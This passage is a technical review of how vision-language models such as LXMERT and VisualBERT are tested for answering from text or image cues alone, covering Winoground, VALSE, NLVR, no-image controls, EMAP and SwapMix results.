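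We could have concluded less from a high score on these edits than from a low one. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model fails near an example but can't confirm that it would handle every other small change. A shallow rule can also get some edits right, such as the change from dogs to cats.

### The same words in a different order

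*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a test that models can't pass by crude word matching. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. For example, one caption describes a lightbulb surrounding some plants, and the other describes some plants surrounding a lightbulb. Four experts wrote the captions and chose the images.

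The model gives a matching score $s(C, I)$ to each of the four combinations of caption and image. It earns the text score if the right caption scores higher than the wrong one for both images, the image score if the right image scores higher than the wrong one for both captions, and the group score if it earns both. If the matching scores are random, the model has a 1/4 chance of earning each of the first two. It earns the group score only if the two correct combinations score highest of the four. There are six ways to pick two combinations from four, so the chance of this is 1/6.

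| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| LXMERT | 19.25 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| VinVL, highest group score in 2022 | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |

VisualBERT passed six examples out of 400 on the group score and LXMERT passed 16. They did worse than random scores would, which seems odd for models trained to match captions with images. One can see how this happens by splitting the matching score into a general preference for the caption, a general preference for the image, and a part that depends on how well they fit:

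$$s(C,I) = f(C) + g(I) + h(C,I)$$

If $g$ is much higher for one image than for the other, that image scores higher with both captions and the image score is zero, even if $h$ is always right. Both models had a group score of zero on pairs from the same photo series, where the images look very similar. Thrush and colleagues think models choose the same image in these pairs regardless of the caption.

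Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) propose a different way of scoring in *Test-Time Matching*. Each caption belongs to exactly one image, so they compare the two possible pairings as wholes and count an example as correct if

$$s(C_0,I_0)+s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_0,I_1)+s(C_1,I_0)$$

Both sides contain the same $f$ and $g$ terms, which cancel, leaving only the fit $h$. Chance rises to one half. The group score of SigLIP-B16, which encodes the image and caption separately, rose from 10.25, below chance, to 67, well above it. The score of GPT-4.1, OpenAI's model of April 2025, rose from 69.75 to 91.38.

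Zhu and colleagues describe the second figure as the first to surpass human performance on Winoground. But the human 85.5 is a group score, based on people who judged one caption and one image at a time. Anyone who passes the group test also passes the pairing test, so people would score at least 85.5 on the pairing test, and probably more. When scored by the same rule as people, GPT-4.1 was still about 16 points behind them. Stronger models have appeared since, so its scores probably understate what current models can do.

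Older or smaller models that score how well a caption fits an image are still weak. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) lists group scores of 7.8 for a version of CLIP, which also has separate encoders, and 17.5 for a scorer based on BLIP-2. *BEiTScore* (2026) reports that its new encoder models outperform the best ones from the original Winoground comparison.

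VisualBERT and LXMERT may therefore be better at matching images and captions than their low group scores suggest, and rescoring them by pairs would show how much better. Winoground also tests more than attention to word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites findings that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual text. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan et al., 2022) suggests that the main difficulty may be combining image and text rather than understanding the language.

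### One wrong phrase in a caption

Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021) scored both models on *VALSE*. Each item has an image, a correct caption, and a foil, which is the same caption with one word or phrase changed to make it false. VALSE covers whether something is present, singular and plural, counting, spatial relations, actions, and what a pronoun refers to. A model gets an item right if it gives the correct caption a higher matching score than the foil, so chance is 50%.

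The team tried to keep foils from being recognisable without the image. They matched the frequency of words in captions and foils, and used language models to suggest plausible replacements for some kinds of foil. Three people then checked each item, and the team kept it if at least two agreed that only the original caption was right. As a control, they tested GPT-1, an early text-only language model, by having it choose the more probable caption.

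| Test | LXMERT | VisualBERT | GPT-1, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of things | 78.6 | 39.7 | 61.8 |
| Singular or plural | 64.4 | 45.7 | 53.1 |
| Counting, balanced numbers | 62.2 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| Counting, small numbers only | 69.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Counting, foil always has the smaller number | 42.6 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Spatial relations | 60.2 | 39.7 | 77.2 |
| Who does what to whom | 45.8 | 44.4 | 72.2 |
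| Average over all tests | 59.6 | 46.4 | 60.7 |

(The average includes four further tests, one of them an older foil dataset called FOIL it!)

On average, LXMERT did slightly worse than GPT-1, which never saw the images. But it was well ahead of GPT-1 at telling whether something is present, and well behind at telling who does what to whom. Parcalabescu and colleagues conclude that the models they tested identify objects well but struggle with how those objects relate to each other.

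LXMERT seems to take a shortcut in the counting tests by favouring small numbers, which are the most common in its training data, over what the image shows. It chose the right number 69.2% of the time when both numbers were between 0 and 3, but only 42.6% of the time when the right number was 4 or more and the wrong one was 3 or less. With 691 items, the second score is almost four standard errors below the 50% expected from guessing.

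In the tests of relations and actions, by contrast, LXMERT's matching score didn't benefit from a strong language bias. Swapping roles can produce absurd captions, such as a ball throwing a tennis player, so the text still contained cues after filtering. GPT-1 used these cues to score 72.2% without any image, while LXMERT scored 45.8%.

VisualBERT's low scores on VALSE are hard to interpret. The two captions it received for each image in pretraining usually differed in many ways, whereas a VALSE foil is almost identical to the correct caption. Parcalabescu and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the low scores, and say that VisualBERT learned a heuristic that does not generalise. Its 46.4% may therefore reflect an unsuitable output more than what VisualBERT can recognise in an image.

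VALSE and Winoground test how well both models match images with text, which they learned in pretraining. Neither benchmark uses the classifier that answers NLVR2 questions after fine-tuning, so their results are indirect evidence about how the fine-tuned models reached their NLVR2 scores. The contrast sets provide more direct evidence.

### Relations balanced by direction

By October 2026, newer models had nearly solved the VALSE test of who does what to whom, but mostly without relying on the right image. In *Readout Blindness*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) scored models on each item twice, with its own image and with an unrelated image from the same benchmark. Qwen3.6, which has 27 billion parameters, got 94.0% with the right image and 88.4% with an unrelated one.

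They then looked for subsets of existing benchmarks that offer no such help. One subset contains questions about whether an object is to the left or right of another. A cup could plausibly be on either side of a plate in a photograph, so the wording should reveal little about the answer.

| Model | Who does what, right image | Who does what, unrelated image | Left or right, right image | Left or right, unrelated image |
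|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.7 | 41.3 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 65.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.6 | 94.0 | 88.4 | 74.8 | 49.3 |

All three models score at chance (50%) on left and right when given an unrelated image, so anything above that must come from the correct image. To measure this benefit, Li and colleagues subtract the score with the unrelated image from the score with the correct one. Qwen3.6 gains 5.6 points on the VALSE test and 25.5 on left and right.

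The subtraction makes the contrast look larger than it is, because a model that already scores 88.4% can gain at most 11.6 points. Measured as a share of mistakes removed, the right image helps Qwen3.6 about equally on both tests:

$$\frac{94.0-88.4}{100-88.4}\approx 48\%, \qquad \frac{74.8-49.3}{100-49.3}\approx 50\%$$

A small gain on a biased test therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the image. Such a test provides little evidence either way.

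The labels in NLVR2's balanced subset are arranged so that any image-only rule scores 50%. The 2026 subsets don't have this guarantee. The researchers picked candidates by their relation labels and task structure, tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3.6 on them with unrelated images, and kept the subsets where both models stayed near chance. A different model, or the same model questioned differently, could still score above chance without the relevant images. For example, What'sUp-A passed this test, but Qwen3.6 scored 33.0% on it with unrelated images when answering in ordinary chat. Guessing among its four choices gives 25%.

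Their main finding is a warning about tests with nearly identical captions in general. CLIP's own matching score is no better than a coin toss on left and right, but the information is there. For each named object, the researchers took the image patches at positions $p_i$, weighted them by how well they match the object's name, and computed a centre:

$$c = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

They then checked which centre lies further to the left. With no further training, this raised CLIP from 49.6% to 90.5% on the same items. A model can fail such a test because its final score discards information that its internal features contain. The same could be true of VisualBERT and LXMERT, although the study did not include them.

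### Shapes drawn by computer

The original NLVR, the other test that Suhr and Artzi recommended, controls for cues in both the sentences and the images. Its images show coloured squares, circles and triangles in boxes, stacked in towers or scattered. A typical sentence says that one box has items of only two colours and a small black triangle touching the wall.

Wu and colleagues tested three multimodal language models on its 5,940 public test examples at the turn of 2024. People score 95.4%, a system built specially for the task in 2021 reached 78.3%, and always giving the more common answer scores 56.2%. The two columns on the right below are calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers that they report:

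| Model | Overall accuracy | On true examples | On false examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 59.9 | 65.8 | 52.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 49.9 | 19.8 | 88.5 |
| IDEFICS | 55.9 | 98.1 | 1.9 |
| IDEFICS, fine-tuned on NLVR | 59.7 | 64.1 | 54.1 |

The first three rows are for prompts without solved examples. With these prompts, IDEFICS, an open model, nearly always answered "true", but with five solved examples it mostly answered "false". Gemini Pro mostly answered "false", so its overall score makes it look worse than guessing. Its accuracies on true and false examples average 54.1%, slightly better than guessing or IDEFICS's 50.0% with the same kind of prompt. GPT-4V's average is 59.1%. The researchers chose GPT-4V's prompt by trying 14 on a sample of the test examples, so a badly chosen prompt is probably not the main reason for its low score.

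These results are less precise than the number of test examples suggests. The set has only 266 different sentences, and each pair of sentence and image appears six times, with the boxes in a different order each time. If a model answers all six versions alike, there are about 990 independent examples, and the standard error of GPT-4V's score is about 1.6 points rather than 0.6. Its lead of 3.7 points over always giving the most common answer is then only a little more than two standard errors.

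Scores from early 2024 are a poor guide to current models. In the October 2026 tests with photographs, Qwen3.6 in chat scored 89.7% on the left-and-right subset and 100% on What'sUp-B, another subset about spatial relations. NLVR sentences often combine several such relations with counting, so success on single relations does not show how well a model would do on NLVR.

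## How much can a model answer with the image or the text withheld?

How much a model can answer with the image or the text withheld depends more on the questions than on the model. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 Google model, answered 58% to 63% of the questions in three video benchmarks without the videos. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark on which six smaller models got fewer than 10% of the questions right without the images. On NLVR2, withholding either input leaves a model with almost no information about the answer.

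### Training without an input, or removing it later

An experimenter can withhold an input at either of two points. The first is from the start of training onward, as in the partial-input baselines discussed earlier. This tests the dataset, because it shows whether the remaining input helps to predict the answer.

The other option is to train a model on both inputs as usual and remove one at test time. This measures how much the model's answers depend on the missing input. A no-image control is one such test.

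A no-image control removes the image or replaces it with something such as a black rectangle or random noise. The model may not have been trained on such inputs, so its output can be close to arbitrary. A low score might then mean that the model relies on the image, or only that the unfamiliar input disrupted its output.

The model may also default to the most common answer. If "three" is right for 40% of the counting questions, always answering "three" scores 40% on them without any image. Always picking the same position can also score well on a multiple-choice test if the right option tends to be there. The baseline for a no-image control is therefore the score of the best constant answer, which can be well above random guessing.

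Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, looked at what nine open models do with a black image. They used 1,000 questions about photographs from four existing datasets and counted how often each model gave a definite answer instead of refusing or pointing out that the image was blank. Another language model sorted the responses, and was right in about 95% of 200 cases that they checked by hand. Five of the nine models show the range:

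| Model | Accuracy with the image | Definite answer to a black image | Definite answer to random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.5 | 40.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.1 | 45.8 | 67.9 |
| Molmo2-4B | 71.3 | 99.4 | 79.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 66.9 | 91.0 | 52.3 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Molmo2-4B are about equally accurate with the image, but Molmo2-4B answers more than twice as often without one. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that has learned to refuse scores low without the image even on questions it could have guessed. The score also depends on what replaces the image. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model answers far less often when the replacement is noise, while the smaller one answers more often. A no-image score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the image and how often the model refused.

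On NLVR2, a no-image control would reveal little about LXMERT or VisualBERT, whatever blank replaced the photographs. Both models should score about 51% whether they normally reason about the photographs or use a crude cross-modal shortcut. Swapping the photographs and counting how many answers change, as Elazar and colleagues did, is more useful here.

### Hiding one object, or the whole photograph

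Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, refined the second kind of test and applied it to LXMERT, VisualBERT and three related models. They call the method cross-modal ablation. It tests the pretrained networks on the job they learned in pretraining, filling in missing words and image regions, so no new classifier is involved. The captions and photographs come from Flickr30k Entities, a dataset in which people have marked the region that each phrase refers to. The test of whether a model uses the image to predict words works like this:

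1. Hide a phrase, such as "girl" in a caption about a girl playing tennis, and let the model predict it from the other words and the whole photograph.
2. Do the same after blanking the regions that cover more than half of the girl.
3. Do the same after blanking every region.

To blank a region, they replace its vector with the average vector of the evaluation data. The input then still looks roughly like a normal image to the network but carries no information, which makes the unfamiliar-input problem smaller than it would be with a black image. They score the predictions by their loss in bits,

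$$-\sum_{i} \log_2 P(w_i \mid \text{other words},\ \text{image regions})$$

where the $w_i$ are the hidden words. One extra bit of loss means that the model gives the right words half the probability.

A reverse test measures whether the models use text to recognise objects. The test hides a region of the image, and the model predicts the object detector's label for that region, first with the full caption, then without the phrase that describes the region, and then without any text.

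All five models used the photograph to predict words. Blanking every region made their predictions up to 25% worse, with the smallest drop for VisualBERT and the largest for ViLBERT. Blanking only the object the word referred to had a fairly small effect, which is surprising if a model predicts "girl" by looking at the girl. Part of the reason is that the detector's regions overlap, so neighbouring regions still show some of the girl. The effect grew when the researchers blanked more of those regions.

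Withholding the text, by contrast, had little effect on predictions of hidden image regions. Removing the whole caption made them only 1% to 10% worse, and removing the matching phrase made them 0.5% to 3% worse. LXMERT's predictions worsened the least. Frank and colleagues suspect that its five layers that process only image regions are enough to work out a hidden object from its surroundings.

Changing the training objective, the starting weights or the treatment of overlapping regions made no difference to this imbalance. The best explanation found was poor training labels. The models learned to predict the object detector's labels, but when a match was possible, the detector's first choice matched the noun people had used only 38% of the time. A caption is little help in predicting a label that is often wrong, so training does little to teach a model to use captions.

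These results don't show that VisualBERT ignores photographs or that LXMERT ignores text. Frank and colleagues tested versions of both models pretrained on the same 2.7 million web captions, before any fine-tuning, and they leave open whether the results predict how well a model does after fine-tuning. The text may also matter a great deal for judging a sentence even if it doesn't for recognising a hidden object.

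Their text-only comparison shows how the two kinds of withholding test can disagree. Plain BERT had a loss of 7.44 bits on the hidden phrases. After further training on the web captions, still without images, its loss fell to 5.39 bits, so it gave the right words about four times the probability just from adapting to caption text. The five models did better than this adapted BERT with photographs and worse without them.

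The drop in performance from removing the photographs overstates how much information they add. A model trained with images can rely on them for information it could have learned to get from the text, and it doesn't get that information from the text once the images are removed. The drop is therefore better used to measure how much the model depends on the photographs. The gap between the full model and the adapted BERT gives a better estimate of what they contribute.

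### Removing only the interaction

The other refinement, which Hessel and Lee call empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), avoids blank inputs. It keeps what a model gets from the text alone and from the image alone, and removes only what depends on the combination. LXMERT's drops in accuracy on VQA 2.0 and GQA, mentioned earlier, come from applying this method to the model.

Let $f(t,v)$ be the score that a trained model gives an answer for text $t$ and image $v$. For $N$ test examples, the method runs the model on all $N^2$ combinations of a text with an image. It then replaces the score of each real example with

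$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_{j} f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_{j} f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,v_k)$$

The first term is the average score of the text over all images, and the second is the average score of the image over all texts. Both include the overall average, so the last term subtracts it once. (One formula in the paper has a plus sign before this term, but the algorithm and the proof subtract it, which is correct.)

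This invented example uses two sentences and two photographs. Photograph A shows two dogs and photograph B shows one. A positive score means "true".

| | Photograph A | Photograph B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are exactly two dogs" | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| "There is exactly one dog" | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The model is right in all four cases. For the first sentence with photograph A, the new score is $2 + 1 - 0.5 = 2.5$. The others follow in the same way:

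| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| "There are exactly two dogs" | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| "There is exactly one dog" | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The new scores label the first sentence true of both photographs and the second true of neither, so only two of the four answers are right. The old score is 2.5 higher than the new one where the sentence fits the photograph and 2.5 lower where it doesn't. This difference is the interaction, which the model needed to get all four answers right.

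Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a text score and an image score comes closer to the model's own scores, in squared error over all $N^2$ combinations. These additive scores don't necessarily give the most accurate answers. In the example, the same scores would get three of the four right if the answer were "true" only above a score of 2. The method measures how a particular model uses its inputs, and a different additive model might do better on the task.

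The first test of EMAP used artificial data in which the right answer depends on the product of an "image" vector and a "text" vector. A small neural network scored 99.0% on this task and 53.8% after EMAP, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

For LXMERT, they averaged the results over 15 random samples of 500 questions:

| Dataset | LXMERT | LXMERT after EMAP | Always the commonest answer | Question-only model |
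|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 70.3 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 44.3 |
| GQA | 60.3 | 41.0 | 18.1 | 41.1 |

(The last column is from the full test sets, so the comparison is approximate.)

On VQA 2.0, LXMERT scores 46.9 points higher than always giving the same answer, and it loses 29.8 of those points (about 64%) when the interaction between image and text is removed. On GQA, it loses 19.3 of 42.2 points (about 46%). The remaining accuracy is about what a model gets from the question alone, so most of it is probably language bias. A question still narrows down the possible answers even though both datasets are supposed to be balanced against language bias. For example, "What colour is the bus?" calls for a colour.

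LXMERT does not combine its inputs on every task, however. Hessel and Lee also fine-tuned it and other models on seven tasks that use social media posts, whose creators had not balanced the data. One task was to predict which of two Reddit posts would be more popular. Their best model on this task, LXMERT aided by a simple linear model, scored 64.2% before EMAP and 64.1% after. On six of the seven tasks, EMAP barely lowered the best model's score.

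On one task of judging the sentiment of tweets, a model capable of using interactions between image and text scored 80.9%, and it still scored 80.7% with those interactions removed. A linear model without interactions scored 76.1%. Most people comparing only the two models would attribute the whole difference to the interactions, which accounted for just 0.2 points.

A large drop under EMAP is good evidence that a model combines image and text, though possibly only through a cross-modal shortcut. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because addition followed by a threshold can reproduce many rules that involve both inputs. If the text and the image each contain a single yes-or-no feature, it can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules, including "answer yes if both are present". The two exceptions are "answer yes if the features match" and "answer yes if they differ". The example with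 the dogs requires a rule of this kind, as do the balanced NLVR2 examples discussed earlier.

### Video questions without the video

No-image controls of recent models give very different results from one benchmark to the next. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on VideoMME, VideoMMMU and MMVU, three benchmarks for understanding video. The models received the question and the answer options, but no video or subtitles. These are the results for five of them:

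| Accuracy without the video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues treat every question that a model gets right in this test as answerable from text alone. This overstates the problem somewhat, because some of the right answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)c$. Solving for $k$ gives

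$$k = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

After this correction, which is an added calculation, the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are about 44% of VideoMME, 57% of VideoMMMU and 54% of MMVU, still around half of each benchmark.

They describe four ways to answer without the video. The wording may reveal the answer, as when a question about how a cookie changes after someone decorates it includes the option "It becomes more colorful". General knowledge may be enough, since people descending a cliff usually rely on a rope. A model can also rule out options, since people don't deliberately pour cooking oil into the sink or onto the floor, so the wok is the likely answer. Or a model may assume the video shows something typical, such as a cat grooming itself, and happen to be right. When they sorted the questions that GPT-5-mini could answer without the video, general knowledge was the largest group on VideoMMMU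 and MMVU, which test college-level and expert subjects.

Newer models improve on these benchmarks largely by answering more questions without the video. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8.4 points on VideoMMMU when neither is given the video. The accuracy gained from the video often stayed flat or shrank from one model to the next. Some shrinkage is inevitable, as with the VALSE scores, because fewer questions remain that the video could help a model answer. Newer models may also have been trained on some of the questions, which would raise their scores without video just as better general knowledge would.

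### The same images with different questions

Singla and colleagues obtained much lower scores when they withheld the image. They took 540 images with their questions from 21 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image. Three build on the original question or on smaller questions about the image. Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone, without seeing an existing question. The tested models had to write an answer, and another language model judged whether it matched the reference.

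Qwen3.5-9B did best of the six models that they tested both ways:

| Question | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten from the original | 45.7 | 5.4 |
| Built from smaller questions | 56.8 | 6.1 |
| Built from a longer exchange and the original | 58.7 | 8.7 |
| Written from the image alone | 42.0 | 3.9 |

On all versions, the other five models scored between 1.5% and 9.4% without the image. Singla and colleagues conclude that the questions can't be answered from the text. That seems broadly right, but the scores are a lower limit on what the models can answer from the text, because some models may have refused to answer without an image and might have got more right if the instructions had required a guess.

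They also take the lower scores on the new questions as a sign that models rely on the wording of the original ones, but their own no-image scores make this unlikely to be the main reason. Between the first and last rows, Qwen3.5-9B's score drops by 27.3 points with the image but only 4.8 without it, so the loss of helpful wording can explain perhaps five of the 27 points. The questions written from the image alone are mostly just harder, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied for them.

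The answer format probably explains much of the contrast with the video benchmarks. A model can work out the answer when it has to choose between a sink, a floor, a counter and a wok, but not when it has to read a number off a chart it can't see. But Singla and colleagues ran their no-image control only on models with up to 11 billion parameters, because running the larger commercial models would have cost too much. Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably score higher than 9% on these questions without images, though it seems very unlikely to get near 60%.

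### Removing part of the image

Removing an image entirely shows whether a model needs it at all. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) removed images bit by bit to test how much detail models need. It first used POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph, with as many "yes" as "no" answers. Recent models turn an image into a long list of tokens, somewhat like the regions in LXMERT. Two of the models lost only about three points of accuracy when a random 75% of these tokens were deleted.

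That is less surprising than it sounds. By the time the tokens reach the language part of the model, each one already contains information about other parts of the image. The researchers acknowledge this, and therefore also covered parts of the image itself in black. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-32B:

| Benchmark | Full image | Half covered | Three quarters covered | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
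| POPE | 96 | 87 | 81 | 50 |
| A-OKVQA | 90 | 79 | 72 | 51 |
| MME | 92 | 86 | 81 | 54 |

Lan and colleagues describe the no-image scores as close to chance. This is true of POPE and MME, which have yes-or-no questions. But A-OKVQA offers four options, so the no-image score of 51% is about twice what random guessing would give, and the model must be using general knowledge or the options.

They also find that accuracy falls too little for the amount of image removed. On POPE, however, the accuracy is roughly what one would expect from a model that uses the image. Suppose the model answers "no" whenever it finds no trace of the object. It then answers every question about an absent object correctly, and its accuracy is $0.5 + 0.5s$, where $s$ is the share of present objects it can still detect. An accuracy of 81% requires $s = 0.62$. With a quarter of the photograph visible, a model could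 plausibly find the object, or a strong hint of it, in 62% of cases.

Covering only the object is a more direct test. The researchers took the POPE questions about objects that are in the image and blacked out either the object's exact shape or the whole rectangle around it. Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the object was present 96% of the time with the full image, 90% with the shape blacked out, and 74% with the rectangle blacked out. For the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B, the figures were 93%, 75% and 44%.

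A black shape with the outline of a baseball glove, at the end of a player's arm, is still good evidence of a glove, so the model is using the image when it answers "yes", even though the glove itself is hidden. The difference between the outline and rectangle results supports this, since the rectangle also hides the glove's shape and part of the surroundings. These results therefore show that a model can pass POPE by recognising the scene, which is a kind of visual shortcut, but not that it answers from the question alone.

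Accuracy also hides changes that don't flip the answer. Lan and colleagues computed a margin from the probabilities of the two answers,

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

If the probability of "yes" falls from 99% to 70%, the margin drops from 4.6 to 0.8 but the answer stays the same. Covering the object clearly reduced the margins, even where accuracy barely changed, so the models depended on the object more than one would infer from accuracy alone.

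Offering "unknown" as a third answer didn't solve the problem of forced guesses. Six of the seven models never chose it when they had no image. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of images that were mostly noise, but never when there was no image. This is another reason for experimenters to report exactly how they withheld the image.

### From cues in the training data to general knowledge

In 2019, the main worry about a model like LXMERT was what it might learn in fine-tuning, such as the habits of NLVR2's small group of writers. General knowledge was of little use, because facts about dogs don't establish whether a particular photograph shows two of them. NLVR2 also had no answer options to compare.

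By contrast, the models in the video tests can often answer a benchmark's questions without having trained on its examples, so the habits of the question writers matter less. But these models encode far more knowledge about the world than LXMERT did and are much better at ruling out options. A question that models could not guess when it was written can therefore become guessable for later ones. VideoMME excludes questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still answers 58% of the benchmark that way.

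Cues in training data are still a concern. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of the questions in Video-R1-260K, a popular training collection, without the images or videos. Training on these questions rewards a model for correct answers that don't require the visual input.

### Answering without an image and ignoring one

A high no-image score shows that a benchmark is a poor test of vision for that model. As with the VALSE results, it doesn't show that the model ignores the image when it has one. Suppose a model gets 58 of 100 questions right without the video and 80 with it. The video must have changed the outcome for at least 22 questions. On the 58 questions it can answer without the video, the model may or may not use the video when it has it, since the answer to a question about a climber would be "rope" either way. Testing this would require a video in which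 the climber uses something else, such as a ladder.

Hong and Quan provide some direct evidence that a model can answer without the image and still use the image when it has one. They recorded whether each model answered a black image, and measured how much the probabilities of its output words changed when the black image replaced the real one. In 28.1% of the 9,000 combinations of model and question, the probabilities changed substantially and the model still gave a definite answer to the black image. (Earlier versions of the paper reported 75.9% because they counted many refusals as answers.) The models answered a black image in about 47% of all cases, so in roughly 60% of those cases the real image had made a clear difference to the output.

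Hong and Quan point out that a black image is an extreme input, and some of the change could be a reaction to the blackness itself. Their test with unrelated photographs avoids this problem. Molmo2-4B gave a definite answer for 99.4% of the black images, but when given a real photograph containing none of the objects in the question, it answered that they were present in only 37.1% of cases. The black-image result alone could therefore make the model seem to use the image less than it does.

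## Do these models rely on misleading image content when they answer questions?

These models rely on misleading image content to some extent, and the evidence is clearest for LXMERT. When a photograph showed an object in an unusual colour, such as a green tomato, LXMERT named the right colour 11% of the time, compared with 72% for objects in their usual colour. Changing irrelevant objects in the image also changed some of its answers, though the size of that effect is uncertain. VisualBERT did so badly on the colour test that its errors are hard to attribute to any particular cue.

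### More answers, more room for guessing

NLVR2 has two possible answers, and its design keeps them about equally common for every sentence. Visual question answering has thousands of possible answers, and some are far more common than others. If 70% of the roses in a dataset are red, a model that answers "red" to every question about a rose's colour will score 70% on those questions without using the images.

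The image alone predicts the answer poorly. Dancette and colleagues' image-only model scored 23.7% on VQA v2, where always answering "yes" scores about 23%. If an image contains a rose, the question could be about the flower's colour, the vase or the number of people in the room. But once the question has narrowed down the possible answers, the image can be a strong hint, so misleading image content mostly matters through cross-modal shortcuts.

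On NLVR2, separate image and text models barely beat guessing when combined, unlike FIBER with both inputs. When Madaan and colleagues ran the same comparison on VQA-VS, a reorganised version of VQA v2, the combined models scored 57.6% and FIBER scored 68.0%. A model can therefore reach most of FIBER's accuracy on VQA-VS by adding up hints from the question and the image, without checking one against the other.

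### Swapping objects that the question is not about

*SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether irrelevant objects influence a model's answer. In one example, the model is asked for the colour of a woman's dress in a photograph that also shows a tennis ball. Replacing the ball's feature vector with that of a soccer ball changed the model's answer from "orange" to "white".

They used GQA, whose annotations list the objects in each image and the reasoning steps for each question. The test works like this:

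1. Use the reasoning steps to find the objects that the question requires, and treat all others as irrelevant.
2. Replace an irrelevant object's features with those of an object from a similar class, for example a bus with a car. Do this for ten classes.
3. Replace the features with those of an object from the same class with different attributes, for example a red bus with a yellow one. Do this up to ten times.
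4. Repeat for every irrelevant object, changing only one at a time.

Context reliance is the share of correctly answered questions for which at least one swap changes the model's answer. Gupta and colleagues compared LXMERT with MCAN, an attention-based model without large-scale pretraining. They also trained versions of both models on the annotated objects and attributes instead of an object detector's output.

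| Model and visual input | Accuracy | Context reliance | Right after every swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, object detector | 70.6 | 45.1 | 38.8 |
| LXMERT, object detector | 83.8 | 10.1 | 75.3 |
| MCAN, annotated objects | 90.3 | 16.4 | 75.5 |
| LXMERT, annotated objects | 91.6 | 18.9 | 74.3 |

LXMERT looks much more robust than MCAN in the first two rows, but it had seen the test images during pretraining, so Gupta and colleagues advise caution about its result. Its accuracy also suggests that this exposure helped. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) reports 59.6% for LXMERT and 56.3% for MCAN on a different GQA test set. LXMERT scored 24 points higher on the SwapMix images than on that set, while MCAN scored 14 points higher. With annotated objects, where LXMERT's earlier exposure to the images should help less, the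 two models are about equally sensitive to irrelevant objects.

Context reliance is also a worst-case measure, so 45% sounds more dramatic than it may be. An image with ten irrelevant objects gets up to 200 swaps. If each swap had an independent 0.3% chance of changing the answer, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{200} \approx 45\%$$

The true average is probably higher, because a fragile answer tends to change under many swaps. If the two models' detectors supplied different numbers of objects, the model with more objects was tested on more swaps and had more chances to fail.

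Some swaps were less natural than the bus and the car, because Gupta and colleagues added random classes when a class had fewer than ten similar ones. Without the random classes, MCAN's context reliance was 40.3% instead of 45.1%. The difference, which they call negligible, is about a tenth of the effect.

They attribute the large drop from 45.1% to 16.4% to better vision, since a model given noisy features may learn to compensate with context. That is plausible, but overlapping regions could explain part of the drop. A detector's region for an "irrelevant" object may also contain a piece of the dress, so replacing it removes real evidence. With annotated objects, which don't have this problem, changing the attributes of irrelevant objects altered only 1.4% of LXMERT's correct answers, while changing their class altered 18.8%.

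Using context is sometimes reasonable. For example, a nearby racket is a good reason to think that a blurry yellow dot is a tennis ball. Gupta and colleagues trained MCAN with randomly swapped context objects to discourage it from relying on them. Its context reliance fell to 26.9%, but its ordinary accuracy fell by 9.5 points.

### Green tomatoes

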